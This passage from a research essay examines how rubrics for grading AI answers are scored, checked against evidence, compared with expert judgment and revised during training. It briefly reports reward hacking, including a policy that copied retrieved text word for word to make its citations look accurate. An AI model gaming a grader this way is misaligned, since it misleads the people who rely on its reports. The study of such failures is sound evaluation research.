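Grouping also increases the penalty from an overly narrow criterion. The tenant's answer fails "names the form to file". It loses 5 of 16 points for this under a weighted sum, but 14 of 22 under grouping if the other group consists of keeping copies (2) and not advising the tenant to stop paying rent (6). A model that often finds solutions the rubric's author didn't expect would often lose all the points in such groups.

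### Why no scoring rule can add a missing criterion

Deleting the sentence about the hearing from the tenant's answer would not change any verdict on the original criteria, so the score would stay the same under a weighted sum, groups or any other formula. A better formula could help with the sales table in dollars or euros only because the two verdicts together contained the necessary information.

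Failure clauses share this limit, because a model writes these new criteria in advance and they cover only what it predicted. They can still penalize an error that a weighted sum does not. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added an unnecessary high-risk medical test to 300 answers. The weighted sum barely changed (+0.3 points), while the reward with failure clauses fell by 5.8. An overall rating can go further because the judge reads the answer as well as the list, and may detect something that isn't on the list. The rating then depends more on what the judge detects than on the scoring rule.

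### Fixed principles and checks on each claim

One way to organize that reading is to turn the answer's own claims into a list of things to check. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JADE*, built such a system for reports on finding suppliers and researching markets. It works in these steps:

1. Experts write general principles for the field, such as checking that a supplier meets regulations. This took under 15 person-days for 17 principles, which the system reuses across 150 tasks.
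2. For each task, the system selects the relevant principles, and a model turns them into yes/no criteria before it considers the report.
3. A model reads the report and lists its factual claims and its main steps of reasoning.
4. Another model searches the web for evidence on each claim, and a judge assesses the reasoning. A conclusion that depends on a refuted claim gets no credit.
5. The final score is the reasoning score, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by the average reliability of the claims. A report with 0.8 for reasoning and 0.9 for reliability scores 0.72.

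In one report, an agent converted a price range of 999–1,199 Canadian dollars into about 730–875 US dollars. The system looked up the exchange rate, found that the conversion was wrong, and gave no credit for the pricing argument built on it. Nobody had to predict this error in advance. The same method could catch the false advice about the hearing, since the court's rules are public.

To test the system, five experts scored 180 reports by six AI models. Their scores had these correlations with different versions of the automated judge:

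| Judge | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| No list of criteria | 0.667 |
| Model-generated checklist | 0.769 |
| The same, with checks on the report's claims | 0.786 |
| Checklist based on expert principles | 0.844 |
| Expert principles and checks on claims | 0.858 |

The expert principles account for most of the improvement. Checking claims added less than 0.02 to the correlation in either case, although a correlation across 180 reports would barely change if the check caught a rare but serious error. The full system costs about 13 cents per report, compared with roughly one cent or less for a simple judge.

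The system did poorly on HealthBench, where its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.228 with those from the physicians' rubrics. The correlation rose to 0.530 after the researchers removed about a fifth of the tasks as outliers, whose rubrics required details such as exact doses. General principles don't contain such details, so the system can fail to detect when a response omits them. Some of the disagreement could also come from errors that the physicians' rubrics don't cover.

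Searching for evidence helps a judge catch errors it would otherwise miss, as long as someone has published the facts. It helps much less with a new result, because the search may find no evidence for or against it.

### Expert comparison of whole answers

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert rankings instead of a rubric for its main measure. It covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, and the comparisons used 220 of those tasks. Experts from the relevant occupation saw the request, the source files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the work and explained their rankings, which took over an hour per comparison. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equaled or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons, so the models and graders were at a similar level.

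An expert comparing finished work can reward a solution nobody expected and penalize an error no rubric author listed. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that a win rate has no upper limit, because a stronger model's work can replace the human work as the standard. Graders must still be able to tell which of two very good pieces is better.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad a failure is. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 3% of their ratings were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and in 23% they judged GPT-5's work to be the better one. A win rate counts all of these as the same loss. A rubric that heavily penalized dangerous errors would at least separate a dangerous answer from a slightly untidy one.

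Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers judge answers better with a rubric or by comparison. They took 30 tasks and their expert-written rubrics from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. For each task, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including depth, precision and judgment. The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years of experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer at each level with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs.

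| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Higher level preferred in a single comparison | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations combine many lawyers' judgments on each task, so they make individual comparisons look more reliable than they were. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 17 lawyers is right about 93% of the time. Rubric scores did not benefit from averaging in the same way. On any single criterion that awarded points, answers of different levels tied about three quarters of the time.

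However, the excellent answers were nearly always longer. For 300 pairs, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one, then asked 12 of the original lawyers to judge again. The rate of preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer about 57% of the time at equal length. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because longer legal answers may be more useful and the rewriting may have improved the weaker ones. But the lawyers spent a median of under two minutes per comparison, so many were probably skimming, unlike the graders in GDPval.

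The intended order is also an imperfect standard, because it reflects what the researchers asked Claude for, which may differ from what Claude produced. GPT-5.4 preferred an "excellent" answer to a "good" one in only 69 of 100 comparisons, and some of the rubric scores that differed from the intended order may have been right. The same model wrote every answer, so the study doesn't show whether comparison would keep its advantage with models more capable than the lawyers.

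### Inconsistent judges and shared ignorance

Graders without a point scheme often disagree widely. In one study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German law exams using a model solution but no point scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.5 points on average. In another study, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a point scheme and 2.94 among those with one. Experts in GDPval agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues add that a single overall verdict is coarse and gives little information about what to improve.

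Some of this inconsistency is easy to reduce. Model judges tend to favor an answer because of its position, so *Open Rubric System* (2026), a project on training with comparisons, runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the results differ. Averaging over several judges also helps. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. But averaging can't cancel mistakes the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers.

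Shared ignorance is a greater problem when the evaluated model is more capable than its judges. According to research that Nagl reviews, model judges without a reference solution agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. Removing the rubric would not help such a judge and could make its judgments worse, since the human rubrics in RubricBench greatly improved even strong judges' choices. A judge can also use a rubric to compare answers. On four American law exams, a model that did this with the professor's rubric did as well as one that used the rubric to score answers.

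The tenant's answer shows where the judge's knowledge matters. Suppose that a second answer gives the same deadline and advice about copies, names the paper form, and tells the tenant to attend the hearing:

| Method | Filing through the website | False advice about the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | Loses 5 points | No effect |
| Original rubric with a general criterion | Loses 5 points | Loses 8 points if the judge recognizes the error |
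| Comparison with the second answer | No loss if the judge knows that both ways of filing are valid | Decides the comparison if the judge knows or finds out which answer is right |

Comparing the two answers also helps a judge who doesn't know the rule, because they contradict each other about the hearing and the judge can see that one must be wrong and look it up. If both answers told the tenant to skip the hearing, the judge would see no contradiction, and even a judge who knew the rule would have no reason to prefer either answer on this point. The general criterion would still let that judge deduct points from both.

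## Revising a rubric after seeing the outputs

The two answers to the tenant contradict each other about the hearing. A rubric author who reads both can look up the rule and add the criterion "tells the tenant to attend the hearing", with a weight of 8. This raises the maximum score from 16 to 24. The answer with the false advice drops from 11/16 (0.69) to 11/24 (0.46), while the other keeps full marks. The author also sees that one answer describes filing through the website and the other describes filing on paper, and can reword the criterion about the form to accept both. The answer with the false advice then scores 16/24 (0.67).

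Several recent systems automate this procedure. They collect answers to the same task, look for a difference that no criterion covers, decide whether it matters and which answer does better on it, and then add or repair a criterion. EvalGen's users did the same unintentionally when their criteria drifted. A new criterion can also be used to grade later answers, whereas an expert's ranking of whole answers covers only the answers ranked.

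### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues built OnlineRubrics to reduce the omitted weight in their proposition about misleading gradients. At each training step, the system does the following for every prompt:

1. The current policy writes several answers, and a control model writes the same number. The control is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
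2. Another model, o3-mini, receives one answer from each, along with the prompt and the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, looks for signs of reward hacking, and turns what it finds into criteria with positive weights. Its instructions forbid criteria that neither answer suggests.
3. After eight such pairs, a model merges overlapping criteria and combines their weights, which leaves about eight new ones.
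4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers on the original and new criteria together, and the weighted sum becomes the reward.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and, separately, on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts. Each prompt had a human-written rubric, with an average of about 10 criteria for everyday prompts and 18 for science and mathematics prompts. The table compares several additions to these rubrics. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge model compares answers to general requests, and the length-controlled version corrects for judges' bias toward long answers. GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

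| Reward | Everyday rubric score | AlpacaEval wins | Length-controlled | Science rubric score | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.6 | 34.7% |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2 | 36.2% |
| With fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% | 39.7 | 36.6% |
| With criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 40.9 | 33.6% |
| With criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5 | 38.1% |

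The last row uses the previous step's policy as the control. Both rubric scores come from separate prompts with unchanged human criteria, so the gains are not just an effect of changing the reward. On those scores, criteria from single answers produced most of the improvement over human rubrics alone. Criteria from pairs did much better on AlpacaEval, where they raised the human-rubric result by 8.6 percentage points. With length controlled, they raised it by only 2.4 points, so longer answers may explain much of the difference.

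One prompt asked for an economical way to make a certain hydrocarbon from glyoxal. The human rubric had 20 criteria, including penalties for impossible chemical structures. During training, o3-mini added a criterion that the answer must not switch languages. A chemist writing a rubric would be unlikely to think of this, but the instructions to o3-mini say to watch for language switching, so the researchers had already anticipated the fault.

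OnlineRubrics adds criteria but never removes or rewords the original ones. If it had added the criterion about the hearing to the tenant's rubric, a valid answer would still wrongly lose 5 points on the overly narrow criterion about the paper form. The loss would shrink from 5/16 to 5/24 of the score, because the new criterion raises the total.

### Repairing criteria as well as adding them

Hasanbeig and colleagues designed RubricCraft to do both. It divides the work among agents with four roles:

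- **Solvers** attempt the task, ideally with different models and settings so that their attempts vary.
- **A grader** applies every criterion to every attempt and cites evidence from the workbook for each verdict.
- **An analyzer** looks for criteria that fail apparently valid attempts, differences that no criterion covers, criteria on which all attempts get the same verdict, and criteria that the evidence can't settle. It also estimates how much each problem changes the score.
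- **A fixer** rewords, adds, merges or replaces criteria while keeping the total number of points the same.

The system then grades again with the new rubric and repeats the process until the rubric passes its checks or the allowed rounds run out. It freezes an accepted rubric, so later evaluations need only one grading pass.

The researchers tested RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using 777 workbooks from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. They counted a workbook as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that needed changing matched the benchmark's reference. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong workbooks, compared with 42.6% for rubrics written from the task and source workbook alone. Of the 190 workbooks that the benchmark's own program accepted, RubricCraft's rubrics failed none, while the other rubrics failed 2.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and applied both kinds of rubric,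 so the rubric writer was roughly as capable as the models it evaluated.

This is a substantial improvement, but repair did not cause it. For the main test, the system checked each rubric against a single attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no second attempt to compare. The researchers also graded GPT-6 Astra's workbooks three times with four versions of the rubrics. On the 105 workbooks that counted as wrong, the average results were:

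| Rubric | Wrong workbooks passed |
|---|---|
| Written from the task and source workbook | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft, before any repair | 32.7% |
| RubricCraft, repaired after one attempt | 32.1% |
| RubricCraft, repaired after attempts by three model families | 40.6% |

RubricCraft's first drafts were already as good as the rubrics repaired after one attempt. The model that wrote these drafts had a detailed prompt and a list of the differences between the source workbook and the reference, while the prompt-only rubrics were written with neither. The evaluation then used the same reference workbook to determine which outputs were wrong, which also favors a rubric whose author had seen it.

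The information visible to the judge mattered about as much as the criteria. The submitted workbooks contained formulas without their calculated values. When the researchers recalculated the workbooks before grading, the share of incorrect workbooks that passed under RubricCraft's rubrics fell by 16–18 percentage points.

After seeing attempts by three model families, the system revised 29 rubrics, including 20 that it had left unchanged after seeing one attempt. Reviewer agents audited 19 of those 20 revisions and judged 11 as improvements, 4 as regressions and 4 as neutral. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. In one regression, the revised rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

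These findings make the 40.6% in the table hard to interpret. On the tasks with these repairs, the revised rubrics passed 61% of GPT-6 Astra's 19 supposedly wrong workbooks, up from 11%. Some of the workbooks that passed were probably correct and differed from a bad reference, and others were false passes. The audit supports the repairs on balance, but models did the auditing, and the system developed the repairs on the same workbooks that the researchers then graded.

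### What prompts a new criterion

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different sign that a rubric is incomplete. Its method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), treats a criterion as too broad if more than two of eight sample answers meet it, and splits it into narrower ones. For example, "Explains how to respond to the notice" might become "states the ten-day deadline" and "says where to file". RRD then drops duplicates and any criterion that favors a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and repeats the cycle until it has rejected 15 proposed criteria.

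In a test of RRD, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers to difficult questions. It was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric, but only 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone. Showing the rubric author sample answers raised its accuracy to 66.8%, and the full method raised it to 73.3%. Most of the improvement over the prompt-only rubrics therefore came from showing the rubric author sample answers.

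Completeness probing, described in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), is meant to expose gaps in a rubric. One model writes an answer that meets every current criterion. A reviewer model, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, then lists what a good answer would still need. For the tenant's original rubric, the first model might state the deadline, name the form and recommend keeping copies, which earns 16/16. A reviewer with knowledge of the procedure would point out that the answer never mentions the hearing. Because this method needs only one answer, it can find an omission that all the sampled answers share, as long as the reviewer can identify what is missing.

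*Rubricon* also has a model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might pass. Together, the two kinds of probe raised the rubrics' average rank correlation with expert-written rubrics from 0.362 to 0.395. Because expert rubrics are the standard, this measure doesn't capture the benefit of adding a criterion for an error that the experts also overlooked.

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace a criterion once all eight of a policy's current answers get full credit for it. They trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts contained the elements the user had asked for, so the criterion that checked for those elements no longer separated them. They replaced it with a criterion for whether the story explained its events. One script accounted for the earlier clues, while another revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure and left the supernatural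 events unexplained.

Replacement criteria that described a flaw raised the average script score by 3.82 points over fixed rubrics, while those that described a desired quality raised it by 1.98. In blind comparisons of 60 pairs of scripts, most human raters preferred the script from the policy trained on flaw-based criteria in 38 pairs and the script from the policy trained on fixed rubrics in 13. A criterion such as "no major event goes unexplained" also lets the writer fix the problem in any way, so a valid script is less likely to be failed wrongly.

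In *DR Tulu*, a model reads the policy's research reports and search results, then writes criteria for strengths and faults that the rubric doesn't cover. One fault was copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The system always keeps its initial criteria, which a model wrote using web search results. Of the criteria added later, it keeps those on which the current reports' scores vary most. Training without these later criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points.

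Changing a rubric during training does not always help, however. When Tian and colleagues adapted the method from *DR Tulu* to video scripts, it averaged 70.4 points, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Their adaptation may have been worse than the original method, but the result shows that the choice of what to change matters.

### Errors that every answer shares

Comparing answers reveals an error only if at least one of them avoids it. Suppose an error occurs in a share $q$ of a model's answers, independently each time. The chance that eight answers differ on it is $1-q^8-(1-q)^8$:

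| Share of answers with the error | Chance that eight answers differ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

Comparing answers with each other is as likely to miss an error that occurs in 99% of them as one that occurs in 1%, but the common error does far more damage.

A missing criterion distorts training only when the policy's answers differ on it, so comparing those answers is a sensible way to find the omissions that are currently distorting training. But training provides no signal for correcting an error that all the answers share, and a benchmark with the same omission scores every answer too high.

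Answers from different models help less than one might hope, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones when the correlation is 0.77, and 2.1 when it is 0.2.

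As models improve, they may share a larger fraction of their errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after accounting for whether the same company had built them. Comparing their outputs would then reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors. This evidence comes from questions with a few fixed options, and shared errors may be less common in long reports, which can go wrong in many more ways.

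The choice of sample answers matters. When GPT-4o wrote RRD rubrics after seeing only its own answers, its accuracy was 62.3%. Its accuracy was 72.4% with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, and 73.3% with answers from both models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably the stronger model, so its answers may have helped both because they were better and because they were different.

Some systems also discard criteria that could correct a shared error. Suppose the model that writes criteria for *DR Tulu* detects the same mistake in all eight reports and adds a criterion for it. Because all eight reports fail the criterion, their scores don't vary, and the system deletes it. *RARE* keeps criteria that every answer fails, so a policy that later avoids the mistake is rewarded.

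Ranking criteria by how much scores vary also gives low ranks to criteria that catch rare but serious errors. If one report in eight contains an invented source and half of the reports have a summary table, the standard deviation is 0.33 on a criterion about invented sources and 0.50 on one about tables. A system that could keep only one of these criteria would keep the one about tables.

### Deciding which difference is an improvement

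Rezaei and colleagues' mistake about limewater shows that finding a difference between answers does not settle which is better. Their system uses o3-mini to decide, and nobody checks its decisions before the new criteria affect training.

RRD and *Rubricon* assume that a stronger model's answers are usually better, so they compare the share of its answers that meet a criterion with the share of a weaker model's answers that do. Tkachenko and colleagues remove a criterion when the weaker model's share is more than 10 percentage points higher.

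The assumption is usually reasonable for the models *Rubricon* compares, GPT-5.1 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but it can fail on errors that only a capable model makes. Suppose the strong model explains how the tenant can appeal and gets the appeal deadline wrong in 30% of its answers, while the weak model never mentions appeals. The criterion "does not misstate the appeal deadline" holds for 70% of the strong model's answers and all of the weak model's. The difference is −0.30, so *Rubricon* would delete a correct and useful criterion.

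The same calculation can keep an overly narrow criterion. If the strong model usually recommends filing online and the weak one usually names the paper form, the criterion "recommends filing online" has a large positive difference, so the filter would keep it even though both ways of filing are valid.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) warns that if a system revises criteria after reading the policy's answers, the rubric may drift toward whatever the policy already does. Its method keeps the initial rubric as a fixed guide, and revisions may clarify the requirements but not change them. For example, "considers the patient's location" can become "asks for the patient's location". The method also tests each revision on separate cases with reference judgments and accepts it only if agreement with those judgments improves.

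This prevents a policy from gradually lowering the standard, but it also means the system can't add a requirement that the original author never thought of. The reference judgments must also come from someone who knows the right verdict. The full method raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points. Those gains don't measure the effect of revision alone, because the method also changed how the judge awards credit.

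A wider capability gap makes these decisions harder. If a reviewer can't tell whether an unfamiliar step is clever or wrong, seeing another answer without that step doesn't help much, unless the two answers contradict each other on something the reviewer can check.

### Longer rubrics contain more mistakes

Adding criteria improves coverage, but some of the new criteria will be wrong. In the RubricCraft experiments, the prompt-only rubrics were 4.9 times as long as RubricCraft's. They covered 57% of the changes that the benchmark required, compared with 46% for RubricCraft's. But they also contradicted 14.0% of the benchmark's requirements, such as an expected value in a cell, compared with 2.6% for RubricCraft's. The audit found that some of those expected values were wrong, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

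The scoring rule determines how much harm the extra mistakes do. RRD's rubrics grow from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20. Suppose each criterion has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a given valid answer, independently of the others. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the answer would wrongly fail 13% of the time with 7 criteria and 33% of the time with 20. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the expected loss would be 2% of the score in both cases.

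The results for *Rubricon* suggest that removing criteria is as important as adding them. During the first round of revision, its rubrics grew from an average of 20.6 criteria to 31.0. Adding criteria from discarded drafts, and then criteria for unmet parts of the prompt, slightly lowered agreement with expert rubrics. The probes improved agreement, and removing about four criteria per rubric at the end raised the correlation again, from 0.395 to 0.408.

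A longer rubric can contain more mistakes whether or not there is a capability gap. The gap makes it harder to remove bad criteria, because an author who doesn't understand a criterion's subject can't tell whether to delete it.

### Comparing scores from different dates

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a benchmark in January. The developers then read its answers, add criteria for the faults they find, and test a new model in June, which scores 0.75. The new model may be worse, or the rubrics may have become stricter. If the developers kept the January answers, they can find out by grading them again with the revised rubrics. RubricCraft can regrade stored attempts in this way, so any change in the score comes from the rubric or the judge.

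Regrading doesn't remove every bias. Suppose each model makes a serious error in 20 answers out of 100, but the two models make different kinds of error. If the new criteria come only from the January answers, the old model loses points for its errors and the new model loses none for its own. A fair revision has to draw on both models' answers. RubricCraft, for example, used attempts from three model families.

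A rubric can also change without getting better. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) follows the rubric for a problem about a rectangle's area through a training run. At step 50, the criteria mostly concerned the outcome. By step 350, they specified the substitution y = 24 − x and the formula A = 24x − x², and by step 700, they had changed again. If the task is to find the largest area when the sides x and y add up to 24, a solver could write the area as 144 − ((x − y)/2)², which shows that the maximum is 144, when the sides are equal. This solution uses neither equation from step 350, so it could lose points there that it would have earned at step 50.

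Changing the scale between steps of a training run does little harm if the algorithm compares only answers to the same prompt under the same rubric. But the reward curve no longer reliably tracks progress. Shen and colleagues report that rewards rose by up to 160% during training with RRD, compared with 10–20% for other rubrics. Because these percentages come from different rubrics, they are weak evidence that one policy improved more than another. The researchers' tests on HealthBench and another benchmark with fixed criteria are better evidence. Similarly, *DR Tulu* found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean a higher benchmark score.

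Keeping part of the rubric fixed makes scores easier to compare. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps its base criteria fixed while others evolve, so a score on the base criteria alone means the same thing throughout training. Tian and colleagues instead fix the number of criteria and the maximum points for each, which keeps the range of possible scores constant but not their meaning. Their system replaced criteria that every script had fully met. On the flaw-based replacements, the same scripts averaged 82% of the available points, a drop caused entirely by the change in the rubric.

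Researchers also need to record which criteria were active at each step. In the published OnlineRubrics algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty each time, but *EvoRubrics* (2026), a later paper, describes OnlineRubrics as keeping earlier additions. If the list starts empty each time, a policy could correct a fault and then return to it after the criterion is gone.

Scores from different dates are hard to compare regardless of the capability gap. But if models improve quickly, developers have to revise their rubrics more often, and each revision makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

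### Authors who are weaker than the model they revise for

In most of these training experiments, the model that revised the rubrics was much stronger than the policy, which had between 4 and 9 billion parameters. In one variant in *DR Tulu*, the policy was much better at research than the model that wrote its new criteria and judged its reports. This variant replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini with Qwen3-8B, the model from which the policy was built. With search tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 31.9 on four research benchmarks, while the policy had already reached 53.9 through supervised training on examples from GPT-5.

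After 1,000 steps, the policy had improved by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the GPT models did this work. A weaker author and judge can thus provide a useful reward, at least when both models are small. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of revision, because the system also had its initial criteria, which GPT-4.1 may still have written. Training on fixed criteria from a web search had also improved an earlier version of the policy.

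Tkachenko and colleagues also tested rubrics written by GPT-5.1 on answers from eight models, including the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After two rounds of revision, the average correlation with expert rubrics was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD. But the eight also included the much weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and a rubric can get a positive correlation by separating weak models from strong ones, even if it can't rank the strongest correctly. The researchers say it is unclear whether the rubrics will keep distinguishing good answers from better ones as models improve.

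A more capable model finds more valid alternatives, which helps a reviewer correct overly narrow criteria if the reviewer recognizes those alternatives as valid. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for other models. This key systematically underrated models that were more accurate than the judge. Suppose the judge answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluated model answers those 80 and 15 more correctly. The judge marks the 15 extra correct answers as wrong. If both models give the same wrong answer to 3 of the remaining 5 questions, the evaluated model gets 83 points instead of 95.

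A reviewer with the same gaps in knowledge could mistake those 15 correct answers for errors and write criteria that penalize them. This would do more harm than a judge misgrading one answer, because each mistaken criterion would also penalize every later answer that gets the same point right.
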